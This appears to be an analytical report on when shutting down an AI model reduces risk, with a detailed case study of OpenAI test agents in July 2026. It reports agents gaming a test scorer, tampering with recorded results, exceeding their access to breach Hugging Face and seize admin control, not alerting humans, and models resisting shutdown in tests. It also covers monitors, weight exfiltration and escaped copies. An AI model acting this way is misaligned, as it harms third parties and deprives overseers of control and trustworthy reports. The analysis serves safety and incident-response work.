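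Adding up the scores would be a poor way to make this decision, because a jailbreak with no capability gain isn't dangerous even if it scores high on everything else. Anthropic's June proposal describes what makes each score low or high but gives no rule for combining them.

For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming the severity, but it doesn't say whether these could include suspending the model. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Waiting for confirmation at that point could allow serious harm, so it would be safer to act on a high score before anyone has used the jailbreak.

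The criteria are also of little use for the other two kinds of danger, because they are designed for judging jailbreaks. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal needed no jailbreak, and a network guard could stop reporting intruders without one.

### Attacks that no single shutdown reaches

On September 22, 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On November 24, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and one of the tools involved was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

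The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It also described "an uplift in capability." These statements can both be true because the agents used familiar methods but worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. An attacker who can try many more targets is a bigger threat, even without more advanced methods.

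On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled cyberattack campaigns that had targeted organisations around the world since at least October, including in government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI's notice uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general because a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to do so (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

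People still choose the targets and supervise these attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news item on the warning. In this respect the attacks resemble the 2025 spying campaign rather than the Medicare breach. The FBI gives no count of incidents, so the size of the problem is unclear.

The NCSC attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to ready-made attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Developers cannot shut down open models that other people are running. The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that someone else operates. Shutting down one of those models cuts off the reseller's customers, but they can move to another model, perhaps through the same reseller.

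Attack software is just as hard to recall. One widely abused open-source tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, 2026, but people kept setting it up. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 control panels for the tool that were visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

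Developers see only part of this activity. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies' services to avoid monitoring. Anthropic's case reports probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. The reports may also make shutdown look more useful than it is, since every case in them involves a model that Anthropic can switch off.

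The NCSC mostly advises organisations to do the basics well, because good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an exposed system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Fixing these weaknesses protects an organisation whichever model the attacker uses. Attacks are also fairly easy to detect currently because the tools create a lot of noise, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

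## The conditions under which shutdown reduces the risk

Shutting down a closed model does nothing about an attacker who uses an open one, but it can end an attack that needs the closed model at every step. Most cases fall somewhere in between. The argument that a shutdown would reduce the risk in a given case has six premises:

1. The harm depends on the model continuing to run on machines the operator controls.
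2. The stop comes before the point of no return, the moment after which a shutdown can no longer prevent the harm.
3. The stop reaches every instance that matters, including internal ones.
4. No narrower measure would do as well.
5. Attackers have no ready substitute.
6. Defenders do not lose more than attackers.

Most of these premises can hold partly, in which case the shutdown lowers the risk by less. But if the premise that narrower measures would not work as well is false, a shutdown may still lower the risk, though a less disruptive measure would have lowered it as much.

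### The harm needs the operator's machines

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that disconnecting a model is often practical and effective when it runs on known servers. But the dangerous activity may extend beyond those servers. A criminal who has saved a working attack program no longer needs the model that wrote it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Gruetzemacher lists five things a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these alone might be enough for it to survive in one region. Plans to contain an escaped AI by cutting off data centres and networks assume that it depends on equipment the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that someone has to check this assumption, because a sophisticated system may have spread to home computers and other devices.

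A shutdown may not end every danger, but it can still prevent harm that depends on the model running. One way to identify that harm is to suppose that every instance stopped immediately and work out what would continue. In the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted, Claude did most of the tactical work, so a sudden stop would have interrupted the break-ins still under way, but the spies would have kept the data they had already taken.

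### The stop comes in time

Harmful AI systems have often not been stopped in time. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, the system was not stopped. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the usual obstacle was a lack of clear authority to act in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and a lack of technical means in cases involving agents and physical machines such as robots.

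The 80% figure probably makes stopping look harder than it is. The database collects incidents of harm, so it is unlikely to include a stop that came early enough to prevent any harm. Many of the incidents also have little to do with hacking or self-exfiltration.

People with the means and authority to shut a model down may still not do it. Perez points to airline pilots, who are supposed to break off a landing and try again when the approach is unstable, but do so only about 3% of the time. A security team could easily hesitate too if it had to take a popular service offline at night on incomplete evidence.

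Automatic limits avoid some of this, because they can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says that detecting and stopping any action that matters to safety must take less time than the AI needs to carry it out. There is some evidence that warnings come early enough for this. In a study that Perez cites, a monitor caught 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But if an agent takes a step every five seconds, that is less than 20 seconds of warning, which is too short for a person to read the alert and decide what to do.

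Shutdown can also help partway through an attack, because many attacks have several points of no return. If an attacker is working through a list of 30 companies, a shutdown after the sixth break-in is still in time to protect the other 24. Copying weights has only one point of no return, when the last part of the file gets out, and reaching it can take anywhere from minutes to most of a day.

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so shutdown must not depend on the model's cooperation. The operator can instead cut the power or revoke passwords from outside. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the existing arguments about AI being hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. An outside control is worth having whether or not Thorstad is right.

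### The stop reaches every instance that matters

A developer may not have a complete list of its model's running instances, because some might be running without anyone's knowledge. In early 2026, METR expected that such hidden deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

The instances involved in an attack may belong to more than one model. An internal OpenAI prototype drove most of the Hugging Face attack, but Redwood Research (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity. Stopping only the prototype would have left the GPT-5.6 Sol agents running.

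Companies' published procedures are not much help in an emergency. Ansari finds that they mostly cover planned retirements. OpenAI emails customers and gives them time to switch, and AWS also helps customers move. This helps customers when an old model is being replaced, but a developer whose model is dangerous now needs to shut it down without that delay. Google has separate consent and revocation procedures for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

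A shutdown does not always have to be complete to reduce the risk. If 1,000 instances are each helping a different criminal, stopping 900 of them removes about 90% of the help, provided the criminals cannot move to the other 100. If instead 1,000 internal instances have access to the weights and any of them might copy the file, stopping 900 leaves 100 that still could, and it takes only one to do so. The developer therefore has to know how the harm would occur before it can judge how much a partial shutdown would help.

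If the normal shutdown fails, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends terminating the system at the infrastructure level, isolating its network or revoking its credentials. Revoking credentials also works on instances nobody has listed, because an instance cannot open the store that holds the weights if its key no longer works. However, the instance might have a second key, and it can still use any data it has already copied.

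### No narrower measure would do as well

Developers can nearly always try a smaller measure first, such as banning an account or disabling a feature. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions going back to an earlier version and keeps full removal from the market "as a last resort". The assessment criticises this policy for not specifying what would trigger a removal.

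Whether a step smaller than shutdown would work depends largely on where the fault lies. Sometimes it lies with one account, as when a criminal uses the model to plan break-ins while it behaves well for everyone else. Banning that account stops the misuse, though the criminal may open another.

At other times the problem is in the model's weights. Suppose that agents at a bank, a shipping company and a university all start collecting passwords that they don't need for their work. None of the three customers asked for this, so banning their accounts wouldn't address the cause. They have nothing in common except the model, which most likely learned the behavior in training. All its instances share the same weights, so even those that have behaved well so far are suspect.

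Not every instance will necessarily misbehave, because each gets different instructions and data. But the developer cannot easily distinguish a safe instance from one that has not yet encountered a situation that would trigger the misbehavior.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a single instance of a model at first seems to be at fault. A user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. It needs more computing power, so it intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own work, which other instances carry out. About 15% of requests to the model get unrelated answers, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour.

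Stopping this instance would end the interference, but the company shuts down the whole model. The incident suggests that the model has a dangerous tendency to seek power and deceive, so another instance with a demanding goal might also interfere. The company also won't restore earlier versions until it knows whether they have the same tendency.

A fault can also lie in what connects the instances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, coordinated on a shared message board. Closing such a board might end the cooperation without stopping the instances' other work, but it would not remove whatever made them join the attack.

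The best reason to shut down a model before trying anything narrower is that nobody yet knows what caused the problem. In the antiviral case, the first wrong answers appear after 1 am, and the security team doesn't finish its analysis until 5 am. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which fixes its cause. A shutdown can contain the problem while the team looks for the cause, and a ban or a filter can then replace it. So even if no narrower measure would be enough at 5 am, one may be enough by the next afternoon.

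### Attackers have no ready substitute

If attackers can get the same help from another model, a shutdown mostly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when it contested a US government directive against two of its models partly on the grounds that other public models had comparable capabilities.

A shutdown can help even if the attacker can switch to another model, as long as that model is slower. Suppose a company will fix a security flaw in ten days, and an attacker using the best model would need four days to exploit it. If the attacker would need 12 days with a weaker model, shutting down the best one prevents the break-in. If the attacker would need only seven, the break-in still happens, but the company has three more days in which it might notice the attacker or fix the flaw early.

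The substitute may also be dearer. The invented figures below are for a gang with $100,000 to spend that earns $3,000 from each break-in.

| Model the gang uses | Cost of each break-in | Break-ins it can afford | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model | $1,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| A weaker substitute | $2,500 | 40 | $20,000 |
| A much weaker substitute | $3,500 | 28 | A loss of $14,000 |

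With the weaker substitute, the gang carries on but breaks into 60 fewer companies, and with the much weaker one it has no financial reason to continue. A shutdown works less well against a government that wants the secrets of one particular ministry, because the government will probably pay whatever the attack costs. Someone deciding on a shutdown should therefore consider who the attackers are and which other models they can get.

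Switching to another model can also delay attackers, who may need new accounts and a new jailbreak unless the substitute is an open model without effective safeguards. The delay could be short, since agents have already switched models without a human telling them to. But a temporary shutdown only has to delay attackers until the developer has a fix or potential victims have patched their systems.

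Other developers can make it harder for attackers to switch models by withdrawing their own at the same time. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company withdraws its model and then holds emergency meetings with others in the industry about whether they need to withdraw theirs too. Attackers could still use open models, so a joint withdrawal helps most when closed models are much more capable than open ones.

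The risk that another model will do the same harm after a shutdown matters much less when the danger is that a model will copy its own weights. Another company's model normally has no access to those weights, so it can't copy them instead. A more likely substitute is another model inside the same company.

### Defenders do not lose more than attackers

A shutdown cuts off honest users immediately, while attackers have more freedom to look for a way around it. For example, a hospital's security team may need approval before sending network data to another company's model, which a criminal would not need. If the same model helps both attackers and defenders, shutting it down could make successful attacks more common, even if fewer are attempted.

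Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a week and defenders using the model stop 90 of them, so 10 succeed. After a shutdown, the attackers manage only 60 attempts, but the defenders have to use an older system that stops 80% of them, so 12 succeed. Judged by the number of successful attacks alone, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if the older system stopped more than five in six attempts.

This comparison includes only losses that change the danger. A shutdown might also leave students without a tutor and shops without customer service, but those losses don't make a cyberattack more likely to succeed.

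A developer could shut the model down for everyone except trusted defenders. Developers already offer some models only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, though the suspension of June 2026 cut off those defenders as well. Restricting access this way works best when the danger comes from the public. It fails if attackers take over the trusted accounts or if the defenders' own instances are the source of the danger.

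In that last case, defenders also lose less from the shutdown than they seem to, because a model that might let intruders in protects them less than its past record suggests. Using it could even leave them less safe than having no model at all.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the six premises to four situations in which someone might call for a shutdown.

| Premise | Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Instances in customers' networks collude | An internal agent is copying the weights | An escaped copy still uses the developer's service |
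|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs the operator's machines | True for every new request | True unless the instances have left attack programs behind | True until the whole file is out | True only of the help that the service gives |
| The stop comes in time | Too late for attacks already prepared, but in time for later ones | Depends on how far the plan has gone | Possible, with minutes or hours to act | Too late to prevent the escape |
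| It reaches every instance that matters | Needs every company that sells access | Needs every company that hosts the instances | Needs the internal instances with access to the weights | Needs every company that sells access |
| No narrower measure would do | False if the developer can block all the dangerous requests | Probably true if the fault is in the weights | False at first, because cutting the connection is quicker | Often false, because the developer can ban the account |
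| Attackers have no ready substitute | Depends on how far the model is ahead | Mostly true, unless the agents can switch models | True of other companies' models | Probably false |
| Defenders do not lose more | Doubtful | True only if a trustworthy fallback is ready | True if something else takes over monitoring | Probably false |

**A published universal jailbreak.** Blocking every cybersecurity request may make a shutdown unnecessary if the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case where it fails. Someone leaks the weights of a strong model, and people use that model to write prompts that get past the filters of an even stronger one. The second model's developer cannot fix the filters fast enough. It considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but cuts off everyone because it concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts.

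The shutdown in this scenario is temporary. The developer gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, tests the fix and then restores the service. If there were no such fix to work on, a shutdown would only postpone the problem. The case for shutting down is strongest when the model is far ahead of its rivals and the fix will take days rather than months.

If instances of the model in customers' networks are colluding, the developer could restrict them to reading data and raising alarms instead of shutting them down. This would make it harder for them to attack, but they could still fail to report an intruder. A full shutdown removes that danger too, provided that the replacement does not share the fault, as an earlier version of the same model might.

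If the developer waits until every customer has a replacement, the suspect instances have longer to act, but stopping them all at once leaves some networks undefended for a while. It might make sense to disconnect the instances with the most access immediately and replace the rest over the following hours.

The developer also has to consider that an attacker may have faked the report of collusion to get thousands of guards switched off. A similar trick has already worked on a small scale. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

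Stopping an internal agent that is copying weights may not stop the copying. If the agent has started an ordinary file transfer, the transfer program can finish without the model. The developer should first cut the outgoing connection, then stop the internal instances that can reach the weights so that none of them tries again by another route.

The developer may not need to interrupt service to customers, because the instances that serve them normally cannot reach the weight file. If the agent behaved this way because of a fault in weights that the public model shares, the developer may have to consider a wider shutdown later, but by then it should have had time to investigate.

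**An escaped copy that still uses the service** is probably the weakest of the four reasons to shut everything down, though it might sound like the most urgent. Shutdown cuts off every honest customer from the whole service but deprives the copy only of extra help, which it may be able to buy from another company.

The copy's requests may also be the best clue to where it is. O'Brien and colleagues note that in cybersecurity it is sometimes better not to alert attackers that they have been detected, so that investigators can learn their identity and aims. The developer could limit what the suspicious account receives while tracing its payments and network addresses, then ask the owner of the server running the copy to switch it off. Shutting down the service would make more sense if the copy were using it for something immediately dangerous and opening new accounts faster than the developer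 could ban them.

### How much the argument establishes

Even when most of the premises look fairly secure, the reduction in risk can be modest, because several small doubts compound. Suppose that 90% of the expected harm depends on the model, that the shutdown has a 60% chance of coming in time, that it reaches instances responsible for 90% of the model's help, and that attackers can replace half of what they lose. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 gives about 0.24, so the shutdown prevents roughly a quarter of the expected harm, before counting any losses to defenders. The calculation is crude because it treats these factors as independent, and a late shutdown might also miss more instances.

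A quarter could still matter a great deal if the harm is a long nationwide power cut, but very little if it is a few stolen passwords. The six premises can show that a shutdown lowers the risk, but whether it is worth doing also depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and on what happens to everyone who was relying on the model.

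## OpenAI's 2026 agent incident: a stop that came late

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop such agents. Once, its on-call staff investigated the agents' activity and advised that the test could continue. The company began stopping the runs on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the last of the attackers.

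The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, and most ran on a research model never meant for release. The incident is good evidence about how a company decides to stop a model, but because no customer depended on these agents, it provides little evidence about the consequences of shutting down a public one. It is also weak evidence that the public models would behave the same way. In later experiments described in OpenAI's technical report, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

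### Why the agents attacked

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI gave some agents enough computing time to keep trying for days, and they rarely gave up.

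The about 1,200 agents that METR found on the unauthorized message board sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. The about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

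METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

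Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did, so OpenAI had to notice the problem itself.

### Late May: the first signs

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note on an internal service that supplies agents with software. The note asked other agents to upload the file. Other agents began leaving similar notes, and by May 26 some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

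Stopping at this point would have delayed some research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. It might also have prevented more than any later stop, because the models were going through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI later found that during one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sometimes earned a reward for it. An early stop could have kept the model from learning to do this.

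But the signs were weak. The agents were mostly asking each other for missing files, and few people would have predicted a break-in at another company from that. Repairing the service and discarding the affected part of the training might have been enough.

### June 27: staff let the test continue

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the software service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

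OpenAI does not say why the responders did not stop the agents sooner. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But the responders knew these agents were acting on systems outside the test, which makes the decision to let them continue the hardest one in the incident to defend. Stopping them would have meant losing some unfinished results and using more computing time to run the test again.

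A stop on June 27 would probably have prevented the agents' next week of activity in the service, which ended when they knocked the service offline on July 4. That alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from new runs that started on or after July 7. The stop would have helped Hugging Face only if it had led someone to investigate the message board before those runs began.

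### July 5 to 7: a pause that was too short

Investigators looking into the outage on July 5 found an unauthorized account and other changes that showed an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. A team had seen agents posting messages in late May, and the June 27 responders had also seen the board, but this information had not reached the people handling the July incident.

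Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had contained the problem without fixing its cause. It had closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a habit of looking for ways around obstacles.

If OpenAI had kept the tests off until someone could explain why the agents had broken into the service, it would most likely have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This would have delayed measuring how well its models can hack. Developers use such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long delay does some harm to safety. But a delay of a week or two would have done little harm compared with the disruption that followed.

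### July 8 to 13: nobody was watching

For the next five days, OpenAI did not realise what was happening, so nobody there was deciding whether to stop the agents. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. By July 13, they had run commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

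A stop on July 10 would have prevented the whole break-in. A stop late on July 11 would have been too late to protect the first stolen credentials but still worthwhile, because the agents didn't download the code until more than a day later.

The attack ended without any known decision by OpenAI to stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

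OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. But even a warning half as early would have given people hours to stop the runs.

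### July 19: from alert to stop

Agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own research computers since July 9. These attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but they eventually alerted OpenAI and led to the stop.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed those keys, and banning only the research model would not have stopped the new agents. By the end of the day, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

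The alert came at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's timeline shows how much the agents did before anyone began to stop them.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Time since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | A security tool flags unusual activity linked to the software service |
| 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents control one of the machines that host the service |
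| 16:48 | 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 hours 31 minutes | An agent solves a task it was originally given |
| 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders begin stopping the test runs |

If responders had paused the runs within half an hour, they would have prevented everything between the first and last rows of the table. At the time, they had an alert about unusual account activity but no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. Investigating before stopping makes sense when a stop would be very disruptive. Pausing these runs would have disrupted little, and the agents kept working while people investigated.

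Completing the stop took another ten days. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all, cut research workloads off from outside networks and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version that it had since discovered. All of this happened inside one company, so OpenAI didn't have to warn customers or persuade a cloud reseller. Shutting down every instance of a popular public model could be considerably harder.

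OpenAI then locked the model's weights in restricted storage. This made it harder for anyone to run the model again, but it also prevented METR's investigators from questioning it, so they had to work from records. They analysed those records with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because people could not have read so much material in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them. If OpenAI had shut down Sol as well, the investigators would have needed another model.

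### How much OpenAI should have seen

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

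OpenAI has partly conceded that the stop came late. It wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have" done so.

The staff have a reasonable defence. Agents often cheat on tests, usually in dull ways such as looking up the answer on a public website. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents launching an attack without authorization, so responders had no precedent. It would also help to know how many similar alerts came to nothing, because if there were hundreds, stopping every time would have interrupted a lot of harmless research.

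The complaint states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If such incidents were that common, one more might not have stood out, but the company also had plenty of reason to write down in advance when staff should stop a run.

"Entirely foreseeable" seems too strong for late May, and the later decisions required less foresight than that. On June 27, there was enough reason for caution without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, because agents had left their test area, nobody knew what they would do next, and stopping them would have had very little downside. The case for caution was even stronger on July 7, after agents had taken over an internal service. Other labs may well have made the same mistakes, but that would not make the restart a good decision.

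### What OpenAI changed

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued.

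OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. Stopping late does not account for all of this, because the company had a second reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. The largest run was still on hold on August 26, and OpenAI does not appear to have said since then whether the run has resumed.

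The new stopping rule may matter more than the pause. Monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they also cover all other tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

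Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue once a monitor has raised the most serious kind of alert, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop the test. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but after such an alert, a run no longer continues just because nobody is sure what is happening.

The two half-hours add up to as much as an hour, which would have been fast enough at Hugging Face if the first page had come a day earlier. An hour could be too slow to stop an agent copying weights, because a fast connection can send the whole file within minutes. OpenAI is working on a system that ends evaluations if the people it pages do not respond quickly, and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. In August these were still plans, and people had to decide whether to stop an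 evaluation.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely. OpenAI uses this computing power all the time, even when nothing goes wrong.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This tampering was experimental and small in scale, and it was meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Both could be correct if the monitors read different records from the ones METR received. In this incident the agents discussed their tampering openly in their reasoning, where a monitor could have caught it, but a future model might not.

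OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. This addresses the failure on July 7, when the people handling the incident did not know what their colleagues had seen. The company has set a time limit for deciding to stop a run, but it has not published an equally specific test for when a stopped run is safe to restart.

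## What shutdown costs

OpenAI's stop in July 2026 disrupted its own research but hardly affected anyone outside the company. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day could do far more harm, depending on what they use it for. A student whose AI tutor stops working can finish the homework the next day or ask a teacher, but if a hospital loses a model that helps it set drug doses, a patient could get the wrong dose that night.

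### The kinds of cost

The table divides the costs of a shutdown into five kinds, with examples from an imaginary hospital.

| Kind of cost | Example | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Doctors type their own letters and see fewer patients | A long stop, and staff who can no longer do the work quickly themselves |
| Harm in safety-critical tasks | Nobody notices that two drugs are dangerous together | No person or other system making the same check |
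| Errors during the switch | The replacement model misreads a patient's weight | Too little notice to test the replacement |
| Lost revenue and trust | The hospital moves to another developer for good | Repeated stops, or one with no clear end |
| Delayed research | A study of a new treatment starts a month late | A long stop, and research that only this model can do |

Switching models can cause errors even if the old model and its replacement are both good. Suppose the hospital's software sends weights in pounds, and the replacement treats them as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) would get a dose meant for someone more than twice as heavy. A day of testing would probably catch this, but in an emergency there may not be time to test.

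Dependence on a model is more about whether people could still do the work without it than about how often they use it. A hospital that uses a model to double-check its pharmacists still has them if the model is shut down, but a hospital that has let pharmacists go would be short of them, and those who stayed may be out of practice. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which learners who had practised with a language model did significantly worse than a control group in a later exam without it.

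Shutdown also does more harm when many organisations lose the same model at once. A single hospital that loses its dosing model can hire a few pharmacists from an agency for the week, but if 100 hospitals lose it on the same night, they all call the same agencies and most get nobody.

Some of these costs overlap, so adding them all up would exaggerate the total. If customers move to a rival, the developer loses their money, but they still get a service and the rival gains the sales. Research delays can also seem worse than they are, because two weeks without a model usually postpones a discovery rather than preventing it. The delay can still harm patients who are waiting for a treatment.

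### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until April 28. Because few people expected the ban and neighbouring countries kept their access, economists could estimate its effects by comparing how Italy and its neighbours changed over the same weeks.

Bonabi and colleagues collected 16 weeks of activity by 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. During the ban, Italian developers' output of new projects and code changes was 6.4% lower than expected from the comparison with France and Portugal. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, output was 15.2% lower and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The output of more experienced developers did not change significantly. Bonabi and colleagues also found weaker evidence that Italian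 developers took up fewer new programming languages.

The fall was about 8% in the first week of the ban, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. People may have been adapting over the first three weeks, but the fourth week doesn't fit that explanation. The weekly estimates are imprecise, so the pattern may be chance.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached a different conclusion about beginners. They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing them down. Even if that was true in 2023, it may not be true of today's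 much better models.

Kreitmeir and Raschky did find one loss. On an average day, about 1.4% of developers closed an "issue", GitHub's term for a bug report or other item on a project's to-do list. The ban reduced this by about a third. This drop could matter in an emergency if the bugs are security flaws.

Bonabi and colleagues found a fall in the first week alone, so the studies' different lengths do not fully explain why they disagree. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a developer did anything on a given day, which would miss someone who worked every day but wrote half as much code, but their results were similar when they counted actions instead. It is still unclear whether beginners lost or gained from the ban, but neither study suggests that software development in Italy came close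 to stopping.

An early version of the second study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by around 50% for two business days among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Output here means publishing a new software release, which only about 2.4% of these developers did on an average day. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, so the 50% figure would be a misleading estimate of what a shutdown costs.

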